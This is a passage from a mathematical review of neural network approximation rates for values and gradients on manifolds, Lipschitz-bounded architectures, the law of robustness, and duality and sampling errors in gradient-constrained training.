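Zhou and Shi (2025), in *Expressive Power of Deep Networks on Manifolds*, prove that neural networks achieve this rate. To approximate a function and its first $s$ derivatives to within $\varepsilon$, a network needs at most

$$C\,\varepsilon^{-d/(k-s)}$$

nonzero weights. Setting $s=0$ covers the values alone, and $s=1$ adds the gradient. For $d=10$, $k=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the values need about 2,150 weights times a constant, and the values and gradient together need 100,000 times a constant. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 32.

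| $d$ | $k$ | Values only | Values and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2,150 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 6 | 46 | 100 |
| 20 | 3 | 4.6 million | 10 billion |
| 20 | 6 | 2,150 | 10,000 |

The table leaves out the constants, which differ from entry to entry and can be enormous. In the proof for a flat cube, one term of the error bound contains the factor $9^{d(k-1)}$, which is about $10^{19}$ for $d=10$ and $k=3$. The formula therefore describes how the size grows, not how many weights a particular network needs. The ambient dimension $D$ affects only the constant.

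The theorem requires a compact, connected, smooth manifold and an ideal function with at least three derivatives. The networks have a fixed number of layers, and their weights have size at most 1. Each unit computes $\max(0,x)^{k-1}$, a power of ReLU.

Zhou and Shi also prove a lower bound. If networks of this type with $Q$ layers and $S$ nonzero weights can approximate every such function to within $\varepsilon$ at every point, then $SQ\log S$ must be at least of order $\varepsilon^{-d/(k-s)}$. At a fixed depth, this matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor.

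The lower bound comes from placing about $h^{-d}$ separate bumps of width $h$ on the manifold and choosing the sign of each one freely. If $k$ derivatives must stay bounded, the bumps' slopes can be at most of order $h^{k-1}$. To keep the gradient error below this for every choice of signs, a network must be able to reproduce every sign pattern in its own derivatives. Zhou and Shi show that the derivatives of these networks can produce every pattern on at most about $SQ\log S$ points, so the network needs enough weights for this number to reach about $h^{-d}$.

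### Charts, splines and powers of ReLU

The proof of the upper bound breaks the manifold into patches. A chart $\psi_i$ gives each point of patch $i$ a list of $d$ coordinates. A partition of unity is a set of smooth functions $\rho_i$ that add up to 1 everywhere, with each $\rho_i$ equal to zero outside its patch. Together they turn the ideal function into a sum of functions of only $d$ variables:

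$$\varphi(x)=\sum_i g_i(\psi_i(x)),\qquad g_i=(\rho_i\varphi)\circ\psi_i^{-1}.$$

Zhou and Shi approximate each $g_i$ by splines, which are polynomial pieces that join smoothly, on a grid with $N$ cells per side. This takes about $N^d$ splines, and the error in the first $s$ derivatives is of order $N^{-(k-s)}$. For $k=3$ and $s=1$, a gradient error of 0.1 requires $N$ of about 3.16. With $d=10$, $N^d$ is then about 100,000, the figure in the table.

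The powers of ReLU are useful because a spline is a sum of terms such as $\max(0,x-t)^{k-1}$, which a single unit computes exactly. The network can also multiply exactly, using

$$xy=\tfrac14\big((x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\big).$$

It therefore reproduces the splines without adding any error. Other parts of the network approximate the charts, and the final network combines the pieces.

This proof doesn't work for plain ReLU networks because it controls all derivatives up to order $k-1$. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero between corners and infinite at them. But a gradient bound involves only first derivatives, and Zhou and Shi acknowledge that ReLU networks can approximate those.

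In experiments with networks trained on the values of smooth functions on a sphere and a torus, the gradient error fell as the networks grew, even though the training loss did not include it. On the sphere, the mean squared error fell roughly as $S^{-2.17}$ for the values and $S^{-1.98}$ for the gradient. On the torus, the two rates were nearly equal, at $S^{-1.13}$ and $S^{-1.17}$. These are average errors, so they don't determine $\nu_1$, which is the largest error.

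### Ideal functions with corners

A gradient bound guarantees only one bounded derivative. With $k=1$ and $s=1$, the exponent $d/(k-s)$ is infinite, so the theorem gives no rate.

The slope of the absolute value function, for example, jumps from $-1$ to 1 at zero, so any function with a continuous slope has a gradient error of at least 1 near there. A ReLU network can reproduce the corner exactly, but if it misplaces the corner even slightly, the gradient error is 2 between the true corner and the network's.

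Corners are common in this setting. In Krishnan and colleagues' example, the best function under a slope limit was a ramp with a corner at each end. Rounding these corners over a width of 0.1 before approximating the ramp raises the third derivative to about 100 times the slope. In Zhou and Shi's construction, the network's size grows with the derivative bound raised to the power $d/(k-1)$. For $d=10$ and $k=3$, a hundredfold increase in that bound multiplies the size by 10 billion. Using a grid with small cells only near the corners might require far fewer weights.

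### How large the weights must be

For certification, the size of the weights matters more than their number, because the product of the layers' norms gives a simple upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. *Error bounds in Sobolev norms for approximations* (Li and Yang, 2026) studies ReLU networks for which this product is at most $K$, so the output changes by at most $K$ times the largest change in any input coordinate.

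These theorems bound the error in both values and first derivatives on flat domains. For $d=10$, three derivatives and a maximum error of 0.1, they give the following network sizes, again without constants.

| Network | Width | Norm product $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 100,000 | 56 |
| Several hidden layers | 316 billion | 316,000 |

The network with one hidden layer uses plain ReLU and achieves the same rate as Zhou and Shi's construction. This result requires $k<(d+3)/2$, so for $d=10$ it covers functions with up to six derivatives. The theorem for deeper networks does not have this restriction.

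The functions in these theorems have partial derivatives of at most 1, so with ten inputs their outputs change by at most 10 times the largest coordinate change. The norm products are much larger, especially for the deeper networks. A network can therefore nearly satisfy a gradient bound even when the product of its norms guarantees only a far weaker one. These products are upper bounds from particular constructions, so other networks may have smaller ones.

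Some increase in $K$ is unavoidable. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) shows this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs at $n$ points. For networks of fixed depth with norm product $K$, this complexity is at most of order $K/\sqrt n$, whatever their width. Functions with $k$ derivatives can match the signs with bumps of height about $n^{-k/d}$. Comparing the two shows that, when $d>2k$, the value error must be at least of order $K^{-2k/(d-2k)}$, or $K^{-1.5}$ for $d=10$ and $k=3$, even if the network is made wider.

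### Networks that cannot exceed the bound

Networks that meet the bound by construction have only a value error, but they need the right activation. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves that if the layers have norm at most 1 and each unit applies an increasing activation such as ReLU to its own input, a network whose gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere must be linear. Networks with these constraints therefore cannot represent $|x|$, which is nonlinear and has a gradient of norm 1 everywhere except at 0. With ReLU, this happens because the network loses part of the gradient whenever a unit switches off.

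GroupSort rearranges the gradient without shrinking it. For example, a GroupSort network can compute $|x|$ with two layers of norm 1. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, sorting gives $(-|x|,|x|)/\sqrt2$, and a final layer with weights $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$ returns $|x|$.

ReLU can do the same inside a residual layer. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* uses layers of the form

$$x\mapsto x-\tau W^\top\max(0,Wx+b),\qquad 0\le\tau\le\frac{2}{\|W\|^2},$$

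which never increase distances. With $W=(-1,1)/\sqrt2$, $b=0$ and $\tau=2$, this layer sorts two numbers. By adding suitably limited linear layers, networks with only $D+3$ hidden units per layer can represent every piecewise linear function with Lipschitz constant 1 exactly. For CIFAR-10 that is 3,075 units per layer, but the number of layers has no limit.

These theorems show that suitable networks exist, but don't give the required size as a function of the error. For networks with one hidden layer, Eckstein also proves that, for a given accuracy, a single width is enough for every function with the same Lipschitz bound. Eckstein picks finitely many functions such that every other one is close to at least one of them, then takes the largest width needed to approximate any of them. The proof gives no formula for this width.

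A guarantee that avoids the gradient error can still require a large network. *Blessing of Dimensionality for Approximating Sobolev Classes on Manifolds* (Tan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on the value error for functions with one bounded derivative. The bound depends on the pseudo-dimension of the approximating class, which is the largest number of points at which its functions can go above or below chosen thresholds in every combination. On a $d$-dimensional manifold, a class with pseudo-dimension $n$ has an error of at least order $(n+\log n)^{-1/d}$ on some function. For $d=10$ and an error of 0.1, $n$ must be at least about 10 billion times a constant.

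This is much larger than the 100,000 for matching gradients, but Tan and colleagues' bound covers functions with corners everywhere, while the 100,000 is for functions with three bounded derivatives. For those smoother functions, the lower bound on the value error allows a pseudo-dimension of about 2,150 times a constant. The existence theorems do not establish whether networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound can achieve this.

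For ordinary networks of fixed depth, the pseudo-dimension grows roughly with the number of weights, but this relationship can fail for special activations. Maiale and colleagues describe a 1999 result by Maiorov and Pinkus that, with such an activation, networks with two hidden layers and bounded width can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) extends the idea to errors that include derivatives. The lower bounds on size therefore depend on the activation as well as the function being approximated.

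### The built-in bound is ambient

The main drawback of these networks is that they limit the ambient Lipschitz constant. A network with ambient constant 1 that approximates position along the horseshoe has an error of at least 3.04 at one of the tips. A constant output of 3.09 has a maximum error of 3.09, so even the best network of this kind is barely more accurate than a constant.

This function needs an ambient constant of 62. Multiplying the network's output by 62 makes an accurate approximation possible, but the architecture then guarantees only a bound of 62, even along the manifold. The mismatch is much smaller on a full circle, where geodesic distance from a fixed point needs an ambient constant of only $\pi/2$, or about 1.57.

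Zhou and Shi's networks don't have this problem, because their rate uses derivatives along the manifold. But their gradient bound holds only if training finds weights close to those in the theorem.

### The law of robustness

So far the target has been an ideal function. Fitting noisy labels creates a separate need for size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider $n$ examples whose labels have average variance $\sigma^2$ around their mean at each input. If a network with $S$ parameters has a mean squared training error of at most $\sigma^2-\kappa$, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

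$$\frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nD}{S}},$$

up to logarithms. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the labels, but a constant Lipschitz bound requires about $nD$.

The law makes three assumptions:

- The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is positive.
- The function depends smoothly enough on its parameters, and their size is at most polynomial in $n$ and $D$.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that the output of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ rarely differs from its mean by much more than $L/\sqrt D$. The data can also be a mixture of such distributions.

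The proof is short for random labels of $\pm1$. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot take both values often, so one of the two values has probability at most about $e^{-D/L^2}$. The chance that the function fits all $n$ labels is then about $e^{-nD/L^2}$. A class with $S$ parameters behaves, up to logarithms, like a set of $e^S$ functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $S$ is at least about $nD/L^2$.

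The law applies only to fitting below the noise level, so it gives no lower bound in Cerviño and colleagues' training problem if the average loss is allowed to exceed that level. No similar law holds for the average gradient. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit every label with an exponentially small mean squared gradient, as the narrow spikes did under an average penalty.

### The law on low-dimensional data

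Bubeck and Sellke show that the intrinsic dimension $d$ replaces $D$ on manifolds whose Ricci curvature is at least of order $d$ everywhere, such as a sphere of radius 1. Their proof also limits the manifold Lipschitz constant wherever isoperimetry holds for geodesic distance, because it doesn't require Euclidean distance. Nobody knows whether image manifolds meet the curvature condition.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST but called the comparison highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so for an effective dimension between 15 and 150 the law gives about 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million.

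Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a network for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, assuming an effective dimension of a thousand or more. With Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of 43 dimensions, a network for the same 14 million images would need only about 600 million. Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz networks have one to two billion parameters, which is more than the lower estimate but well below the higher one. The dimension is too uncertain for us to determine from the law whether current networks are big enough.

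In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/S}$ on the Lipschitz constant for any bounded data. The bound doesn't assume isoperimetry, but it is weaker by a factor of $\sqrt D$. They also show that in the worst case the Lipschitz constant must be of order $n^{1/D}$, however large the network is, because $n$ points in a bounded space become crowded and close neighbours can have different labels. On a $d$-dimensional manifold, the same argument gives $n^{1/d}$. For 60,000 points, this is about 3 when $d=10$ and about 245 when $d=2$.

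*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on the size of the weights for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that networks with two hidden layers and unlimited weights can violate the law. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) weakens the isoperimetry assumption and allows training examples that depend on one another, as in a Markov chain.

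For classifiers, *The Price of Robustness* (2026) shows that a network with too few parameters for its data must have either steep scores or weak confidence, and both reduce the certified radius. However, *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) finds that protecting only a small neighbourhood of each training point can take far fewer parameters. When this neighbourhood is small compared with the distance between classes, ReLU networks need about $\sqrt n$ parameters up to logarithms, no more than for fitting the labels alone. They need more as the protected radius approaches the distance between classes. These small networks need not satisfy a gradient bound, because keeping the label constant inside each neighbourhood does not limit the slope between neighbourhoods.

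## What duality and finite data add to the constraint violation

A large network class may contain a network that nearly meets the ideal function's gradient bound, but training can return a different one. Cerviño and colleagues search for such a network by adjusting multipliers and use samples in place of the true data distribution. Both steps can increase the violation of the bound beyond what approximation error causes.

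Four numbers help to keep these errors apart. All of them refer to the same limit $\epsilon$ on the average loss.

- $P_{\text{hull}}$ is the smallest squared gradient bound that an ideal function can meet.
- $P_{\text{net}}$ is the smallest squared gradient bound that a network can meet.
- $D_{\text{net}}$ is the optimal value of the dual problem for networks.
- $\hat D$ is the same dual value computed from $N$ samples.

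Training at best finds $\hat D$, while the number we want is $P_{\text{net}}$.

### The ideal problem has no duality gap

The ideal functions are weighted averages of networks and limits of such averages, which together form the convex hull of the network class. If two functions satisfy the gradient constraint, so does their average, because its gradient is the average of theirs and so has norm at most $L$. If the loss is convex, the average function's loss is at most the average of the two losses.

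The problem over the hull is therefore convex. If some function in the hull has an average loss strictly below $\epsilon$, then by a standard theorem, minimising and maximising in either order gives the same value, so the dual value over the hull equals $P_{\text{hull}}$.

Averaging the weights of two networks is different from averaging their outputs. For example, $a\tanh(wx)$ computes $\tanh(x)$ both for $(a,w)=(1,1)$ and for $(a,w)=(-1,-1)$, but the average of these weights is $(0,0)$, which gives the zero function.

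Chamon and colleagues show that the duality gap can be zero even when the loss is not convex. Their proof for classification requires a function space in which we can splice any two functions, using one on part of the inputs and the other on the rest. The proof does not help with gradient bounds, because splicing two smooth functions usually creates a jump.

### Restricting the problem to networks opens a gap

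In the earlier segment example, $x$ runs from $-1$ to $1$, the labels at the ends are $-1$ and $+1$, and the loss is the absolute error. The function $sx$ has an average loss of $1-s$, so with $\epsilon=0.2$ the best ideal slope is 0.8 and $P_{\text{hull}}=0.64$.

Suppose the network class contains only the functions $0$ and $x$. Only $x$ meets the loss limit, so $P_{\text{net}}=1$. The Lagrangian is $0.8\mu$ for the function $0$ and $1-0.2\mu$ for $x$. The smaller of these is largest at $\mu=1$, where both equal 0.8. So $D_{\text{net}}=0.8$, and the duality gap is 0.2.

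Richer classes have smaller gaps. The table compares this class with two others, whose slopes are 0.1 and 0.01 apart.

| Slopes in the class | $\nu$ | $D_{\text{net}}$ | $P_{\text{net}}$ | Gap | Guaranteed limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.200 | None |
| 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.643 | 0.723 | 0.080 | 0.173 |
| 0.005, 0.015, …, 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

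The last column comes from the proof by Cerviño and colleagues, with the square root and sign corrected. The proof tightens the loss limit in the ideal problem to $\epsilon-K_\ell\nu_0$. Let $P'$ be the optimal value of this tighter problem and $\mu'$ the multiplier of its loss constraint. The argument then has two steps:

1. Use the multipliers of the tighter ideal problem in the network dual. Minimising over networks cannot give a lower value than minimising over the whole hull, and restoring the original limit lowers the value by $\mu'K_\ell\nu_0$. Therefore $D_{\text{net}}\ge P'-\mu'K_\ell\nu_0$.
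2. Approximate the solution of the tighter problem with a network. The network meets the original loss limit, and its squared gradient is at most $(\sqrt{P'}+\nu_1)^2$. Therefore $P_{\text{net}}\le(\sqrt{P'}+\nu_1)^2$.

Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives

$$P_{\text{net}}-D_{\text{net}}\le\mu'K_\ell\nu_0+2\nu_1\sqrt{P'}+\nu_1^2.$$

The class with slopes 0 and 1 has no guarantee because its tightened loss limit would be negative. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) notes that this kind of proof fails for equality constraints. A gradient bound avoids that problem because it is an inequality.

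The gap can still be large if $\mu'$ is large. The gradient multipliers always average to 1, so only the loss multiplier can grow. Suppose some network has squared gradients of at most $R^2$ and an average loss $\xi$ below the tightened limit. Its Lagrangian is at most $R^2-\mu'\xi$, and the dual value is never negative, so $\mu'\le R^2/\xi$. Chamon and colleagues prove a similar result for constraints on average losses. With $R=1$ and $\xi=0.01$, $\mu'$ could be as large as 100, and a value error of 0.001 could then add 0.1 to the gap.

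### Replacing expectations with samples

The sampling error in the loss is the largest difference, over all networks in the class, between the average loss on $N$ samples and the true average loss. Let $\zeta$ be an upper bound on this error that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Chamon and colleagues give a formula for $\zeta$ in terms of the VC dimension, which, like the pseudo-dimension, measures a class's flexibility. For losses between 0 and 1, a VC dimension of 1,000 and $\delta=0.01$, the formula gives $\zeta$ of about 0.12 for a million samples and 0.014 for 100 million.

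We restrict the problem to networks before sampling because the reverse order would require the sampling error to be small over the entire convex hull. Chamon and colleagues point out that this hull generally has infinite VC dimension, even when the network class has finite VC dimension.

Enforcing the constraints exactly on the samples can also fail. Chamon and colleagues give an example with two candidate functions, the better of which satisfies two constraints with equality. Sampling error makes this function violate one constraint or the other with probability 1, so the learner always picks the worse candidate, whose loss is twice as high. More samples do not help, because any violation, however small, excludes the better function.

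### What the two propositions guarantee

Cerviño and colleagues combine these errors in their Proposition 1. With probability at least $1-5\delta$,

$$|P_{\text{net}}-\hat D|\le O(\nu)+(1+\Delta)\,\zeta+O(\hat\zeta).$$

The $O(\nu)$ term covers the duality gap. The next term is the sampling error in the loss, multiplied by $1+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the larger of the loss multipliers in the true and sampled dual problems. A strict loss limit therefore increases the effect of the same sampling error. The last term contains $\hat\zeta$, the sampling error in the network's average output, which the proof uses to bound the sampling error in the gradients.

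Proposition 1 concerns only the optimal value. It lets us estimate the smallest gradient bound the class can achieve, but it does not produce a network that achieves it.

Proposition 2 is about a network. Let $\hat\mu$ be the optimal loss multiplier in the sampled problem. Again with probability at least $1-5\delta$, at least one network $f$ that minimises the sampled Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers satisfies

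$$\max_{z\in M}\|\nabla_M f(z)\|^2\le P_{\text{net}}+O(\nu)+O(\hat\zeta)+\hat\mu\left|\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\ell(f(x_n),y_n)-\epsilon\right|,$$

and its true average loss is at most $\epsilon+\zeta$.

The final term of the gradient bound depends on how far the network's sampled loss is from the limit. A network that fits the data more closely than the limit requires may be steeper than it needs to be. In the class containing only $0$ and $x$, the function $x$ has a loss of 0, while the limit is 0.2. With $\mu=1$, the final term is 0.2, which equals the difference between the squared slope of $x$, which is 1, and the dual value of 0.8. We can measure the sampled loss, but we may know $\hat\mu$ only approximately.

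### One good minimiser

Proposition 2 guarantees that a good minimiser exists, but there may also be bad ones. At $\mu=1$, the functions $0$ and $x$ both minimise the Lagrangian. The function $x$ meets the loss limit, but $0$ has a loss of 1, five times the limit.

The existence proof uses the slope of the dual value with respect to $\mu$. At an optimum with $\mu>0$, some weighted average of the minimisers' loss violations must be zero. Here the violations are 0.8 for the function $0$ and $-0.2$ for $x$, so weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give an average of zero. The average could not be zero if every minimiser violated the limit, so at least one must meet it.

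This argument is weaker when there are several constraints. Suppose one minimiser violates the first constraint by 1 and meets the second with 1 to spare, while another does the reverse. Their average violation is zero for both constraints, but neither minimiser meets both. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) makes the same point about non-convex problems in general. Optimal multipliers determine only an average over possibly several near-minimisers, so proving that a single one is feasible requires a separate argument.

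Cerviño and colleagues apply the averaging argument first to the loss and then to the gradients. This does not ensure that the same network satisfies both bounds, and the gradient step can fail by itself. Suppose two networks have equal loss, but their squared gradients at two sample points are $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$. The dual problem gives the points equal weight and has a value of 2, but each network's largest squared gradient is 4.

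A richer class would avoid this failure. The average of the two networks could have squared gradients of only $(1,1)$, so a network close to this average would have a much lower Lagrangian than either original. A complete proof would have to show how quickly such failures disappear as $\nu$ shrinks.

### The assumption that links gradients to values

Both propositions also rely on Assumption 3, which requires a constant $G$ such that any two networks in the class satisfy

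$$\|\nabla_M f_1(z)-\nabla_M f_2(z)\|\le G\,|f_1(z)-f_2(z)|$$

at every point $z$. The functions $x$ and $0$ violate it at $x=0$, just as $\tanh(x)$ and $\tanh(-x)$ do, and so do any two functions that cross with different slopes.

The assumption excludes almost every useful network class. Let $g=f_1-f_2$, and move along a path on $M$ at unit speed. The assumption implies that $g$ changes at a rate of at most $G|g|$, so after a distance $s$,

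$$|g(s)|\le|g(0)|\,e^{Gs}.$$

Therefore, if the two networks agree at one point of a connected manifold, they agree everywhere. Most networks have an adjustable constant, or bias, in their last layer, which we could change to make any two networks agree at a chosen point. They would then be identical, so the class could contain only one function and its vertical shifts.

Cerviño and colleagues call the assumption Lipschitz gradients, which usually means that a single network's gradient changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance. Hyperbolic tangent networks with bounded weights have this property, and the proof uses it later to compare gradients at nearby points. But it does not guarantee that when sample averages of the outputs are accurate, sample averages of the squared gradients are accurate too.

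For example, suppose the earlier function, which has slopes of size 10 on 1% of the unit circle, is a triangular bump there and zero elsewhere. If 100 random samples all miss the bump, the sampled average output is 0 instead of about 0.0016, a small error, but the sampled average squared slope is 0 instead of 1.

### Assuming that the gradients themselves converge

The natural repair is to drop Assumption 3 and require the sample averages of the squared gradients to be accurate for every network at once. This is called uniform convergence, and the first half of Proposition 1 does not even need it for gradients. The best network's largest gradient at the samples cannot exceed its largest gradient on the manifold, so

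$$\hat D\le P_{\text{net}}+\hat\mu\,\zeta.$$

The other half limits how far $\hat D$ can fall below $P_{\text{net}}$. Let $\mu^*$ and $\lambda^*$ be the optimal multipliers for the true distribution. We can use them in the sampled problem, after rescaling $\lambda^*$ so that it averages to 1 over the samples. If the sampling error in the squared gradients weighted by $\lambda^*$ is at most $\zeta_1$ for every network, then

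$$P_{\text{net}}\le\hat D+(P_{\text{net}}-D_{\text{net}})+\mu^*\zeta+\zeta_1.$$

Smooth networks with bounded weights can meet this requirement. A small change in the weights then changes the gradients only slightly, so it is enough to check a finite grid of networks. If the grid has $e^S$ networks, the squared gradients are at most $R^2$ and $\lambda^*$ is at most $b$, the sampling error before rescaling is at most

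$$bR^2\sqrt{\frac{S+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number $S$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. With $S=1{,}000$, a million samples, $\delta=0.01$ and $b=R=1$, the error is about 0.022. With $b=100$ it is about 2.2, and bringing it back to 0.022 takes 10,000 times as many samples.

The repair therefore depends on the size of the optimal multipliers. If they concentrate on a set of zero area, as they do for two points in the plane with opposite labels, no finite $b$ exists. Capping the multipliers would restore a finite $b$ but could lower the dual value.

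Uniform convergence also controls only averages. Chamon and Ribeiro guarantee that pointwise constraints on a loss hold everywhere except on a small share of the data. For a gradient bound, that share could contain a very steep region, so their guarantee does not establish Proposition 2's bound on the largest gradient. Establishing that bound also requires a limit on how much the gradient changes between samples.

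### Why training can keep violating a constraint

The class containing only $0$ and $x$ also shows how training can oscillate. When $\mu$ is below 1, the Lagrangian is minimised by the function $0$, which violates the loss limit by 0.8, so $\mu$ rises. When $\mu$ is above 1, the minimiser is $x$, whose loss is 0.2 below the limit, so $\mu$ falls at a quarter of the speed at which it rose.

In the long run, training returns the function $0$ on one iteration in five and violates the loss limit each time. Smaller steps keep $\mu$ closer to 1 but do not change this fraction. In the class with slopes 0.1 apart, training would alternate between slopes of 0.75 and 0.85, and the loss would exceed its limit by only 0.05.

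Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, observed similar oscillations in a real training problem. They trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, to predict whether a person would reoffend. The constraints required the predictions to stay nearly the same, on average, when the person's recorded gender or race changed. After its accuracy settled, the network still violated each constraint but one on 30–45% of the iterations, and it violated at least one on 85% of the iterations shown.

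Chamon and colleagues have a guarantee for a randomised predictor, which picks one of the networks from training at random for each prediction. Its expected loss meets every limit up to the sampling error and a term that shrinks as training continues. They have no guarantee that the last network meets the constraints. Elenter and colleagues object that the randomised predictor requires storing a growing collection of networks and makes the predictions harder to explain.

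Randomisation is even less suitable for a gradient bound, because two nearby inputs sent to different networks can produce outputs that differ by much more than either network's gradient bound allows. Averaging the outputs avoids this because the average lies in the convex hull. In the example, averaging $x$ and $0$ with weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives $0.8x$, which meets the loss limit exactly and has the ideal squared slope of 0.64. But every prediction then requires running all the stored networks.

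### A bound for every minimiser

Elenter and colleagues prove a stronger result for constraints on average losses. Their theorem covers every network that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. Suppose that there are $m$ constraints and that every ideal function has a network within $\nu$ of it in the $L^2$ norm, the square root of the mean squared difference between their outputs. Each constraint value of the network then differs from that of the ideal solution by at most

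$$K_\ell\left[1+\frac{K_\ell\beta}{\sigma c}(1+\Delta)\right]\sqrt{\frac{2mK_\ell\nu}{c}(1+\Lambda)}.$$

Here $c$ measures how strongly the objective curves upward, $\beta$ bounds how quickly the derivatives of the losses change, and $\sigma$ measures how independent the constraints are of one another. $\Lambda$ is the sum of the network problem's multipliers, and $\Delta$ is the larger of this sum and the same sum for the ideal problem. The ideal solution meets every constraint, so the expression also bounds the network's violation.

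With one constraint and every constant except $\nu$ equal to 1, the limit on the violation is 0.6 for $\nu=0.01$ and 0.06 for $\nu=0.0001$. Reducing the approximation error a hundredfold reduces this limit only tenfold. The square root appears because the dual function is curved near its maximum. Changing the function's value by $\nu$ can shift the multipliers that maximize it by about $\sqrt\nu$, and the constraint values change with them.

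When Elenter and colleagues made the network class richer, the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten, which is consistent with the role of $\nu$. The last network's accuracy and violations were also similar to those of the randomised predictor. Elenter and colleagues extend the theorem to imperfect training by adding the optimisation error and a term proportional to the step size to the approximation error under the square root. That version applies to the multipliers with the best dual value during training, which need not be the last ones.

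### Why the theorem does not cover gradient bounds

The theorem allows only finitely many constraints, but a gradient bound applies at every point of the manifold. Treating $N$ samples as $N$ separate constraints does not solve this, because the guarantee becomes weaker by a factor of at least $\sqrt N$ than with one sample, or at least 100 for 10,000 samples. Constraints at neighbouring points are also nearly the same, so $\sigma$ would approach zero as the samples became denser.

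Boero and colleagues use a multiplier function instead of a finite list of multipliers. This deals with the number of constraints, but they constrain losses rather than gradients.

The bigger obstacle is that Elenter and colleagues require each constraint to be Lipschitz in the $L^2$ norm, and a gradient at a point is not. As $\nu$ shrinks, the earlier function $\nu\sin(x/\nu^2)$ approaches zero in this norm while its slope at $x=0$ grows without limit.

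We could instead measure distance by the largest differences in value and gradient. The squared gradient would then be Lipschitz, but the theorem also requires an objective that curves upward in the same measure of distance. The mean squared error doesn't, because adding a narrow spike to a function can change its gradient a lot while barely changing the average error. The objective of Cerviño and colleagues is $\rho$, which has no curvature.

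A weaker result does hold for every minimiser. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two networks that minimise the Lagrangian at the same multipliers, and let $w$ be the distribution formed by the gradient multipliers. The average of $f_1$ and $f_2$ has a weighted squared gradient that is lower than their mean by a quarter of the weighted squared difference between their gradients. Some network approximates this average, and its Lagrangian cannot be below the minimum. If the average's gradient has norm at most $R$, it follows that

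$$\int_M\|\nabla_M f_1-\nabla_M f_2\|^2\,w\,dV\le4\left(\mu K_\ell\nu_0+2R\nu_1+\nu_1^2\right).$$

With $\mu K_\ell=1.6$, $R=1$ and both errors equal to 0.01, the root-mean-square difference between the gradients is at most 0.38. If both errors are 0.0001, it is at most 0.038. The square root of $\nu$ appears again, this time in a bound on the difference between gradients.

It limits the difference only where $w$ puts weight. In the earlier example on the interval from 0 to 3, all the weight lay between 0 and 1. Even with optimal multipliers, two minimisers could therefore have very different gradients between 1 and 3, and one could violate the gradient bound there by any amount.

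In practice, one way to choose among the networks that training produces is to save many of them, discard those whose loss on held-out data exceeds $\epsilon$, and keep the one whose largest gradient over a fresh set of sample points is smallest. In the class with slopes 0.1 apart, this would select the slope 0.85, the best the class allows. For networks whose slope varies, this method checks the gradient only at the sample points.

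## Checking the bound between sampled points

To turn the largest gradient at a set of sample points into an upper bound for the whole manifold, we need to know how quickly the gradient can change between samples.

Suppose that the norm of the manifold gradient changes by at most $H$ per unit of geodesic distance, and that every point of $M$ is within distance $r$ of a sample. Start at the point where the gradient is largest and move to the nearest sample. The norm falls by at most $Hr$ on the way, so

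$$\max_n\|\nabla_M f(x_n)\|\ \le\ \max_{z\in M}\|\nabla_M f(z)\|\ \le\ \max_n\|\nabla_M f(x_n)\|+Hr.$$

For the function $3x_1+4x_2$ on the unit circle, $H=5$. With 158 evenly spaced samples, every point of the circle is within 0.02 of a sample, so the sampled maximum is too low by at most 0.1.

The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. To put every point of a unit cube within 0.01 of a sample in each coordinate, we can divide the cube into cells of width 0.02 and sample the centre of each, which takes $50^d$ points.

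| $d$ | Grid points | Greatest distance to a grid point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 313 million | 0.022 |
| 10 | about $10^{17}$ | 0.032 |
| 20 | about $10^{34}$ | 0.045 |

Arranging the points more efficiently than a grid would not reduce their number enough. For $d=10$, any arrangement needs at least $4\times10^{14}$ balls of radius 0.032 to cover the cube. Random samples do worse than a grid because they leave gaps. For $d=2$, it takes about 98,000 random points on average to put one in every cell of width 0.01, which gives the same guarantee as the 2,500 grid points.

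CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Even if they formed a perfect grid in a ten-dimensional unit cube, some points would be a distance $r$ of about 0.54 from the nearest image. With $H=5$, the correction $Hr$ would be 2.7.

Certifying a single input doesn't require covering the manifold. If the gradient at $x$ has norm $g$, the output changes by at most $gs+Hs^2/2$ within distance $s$, so the decision cannot change within

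$$\frac{\sqrt{g^2+2H|f(x)|}-g}{H}.$$

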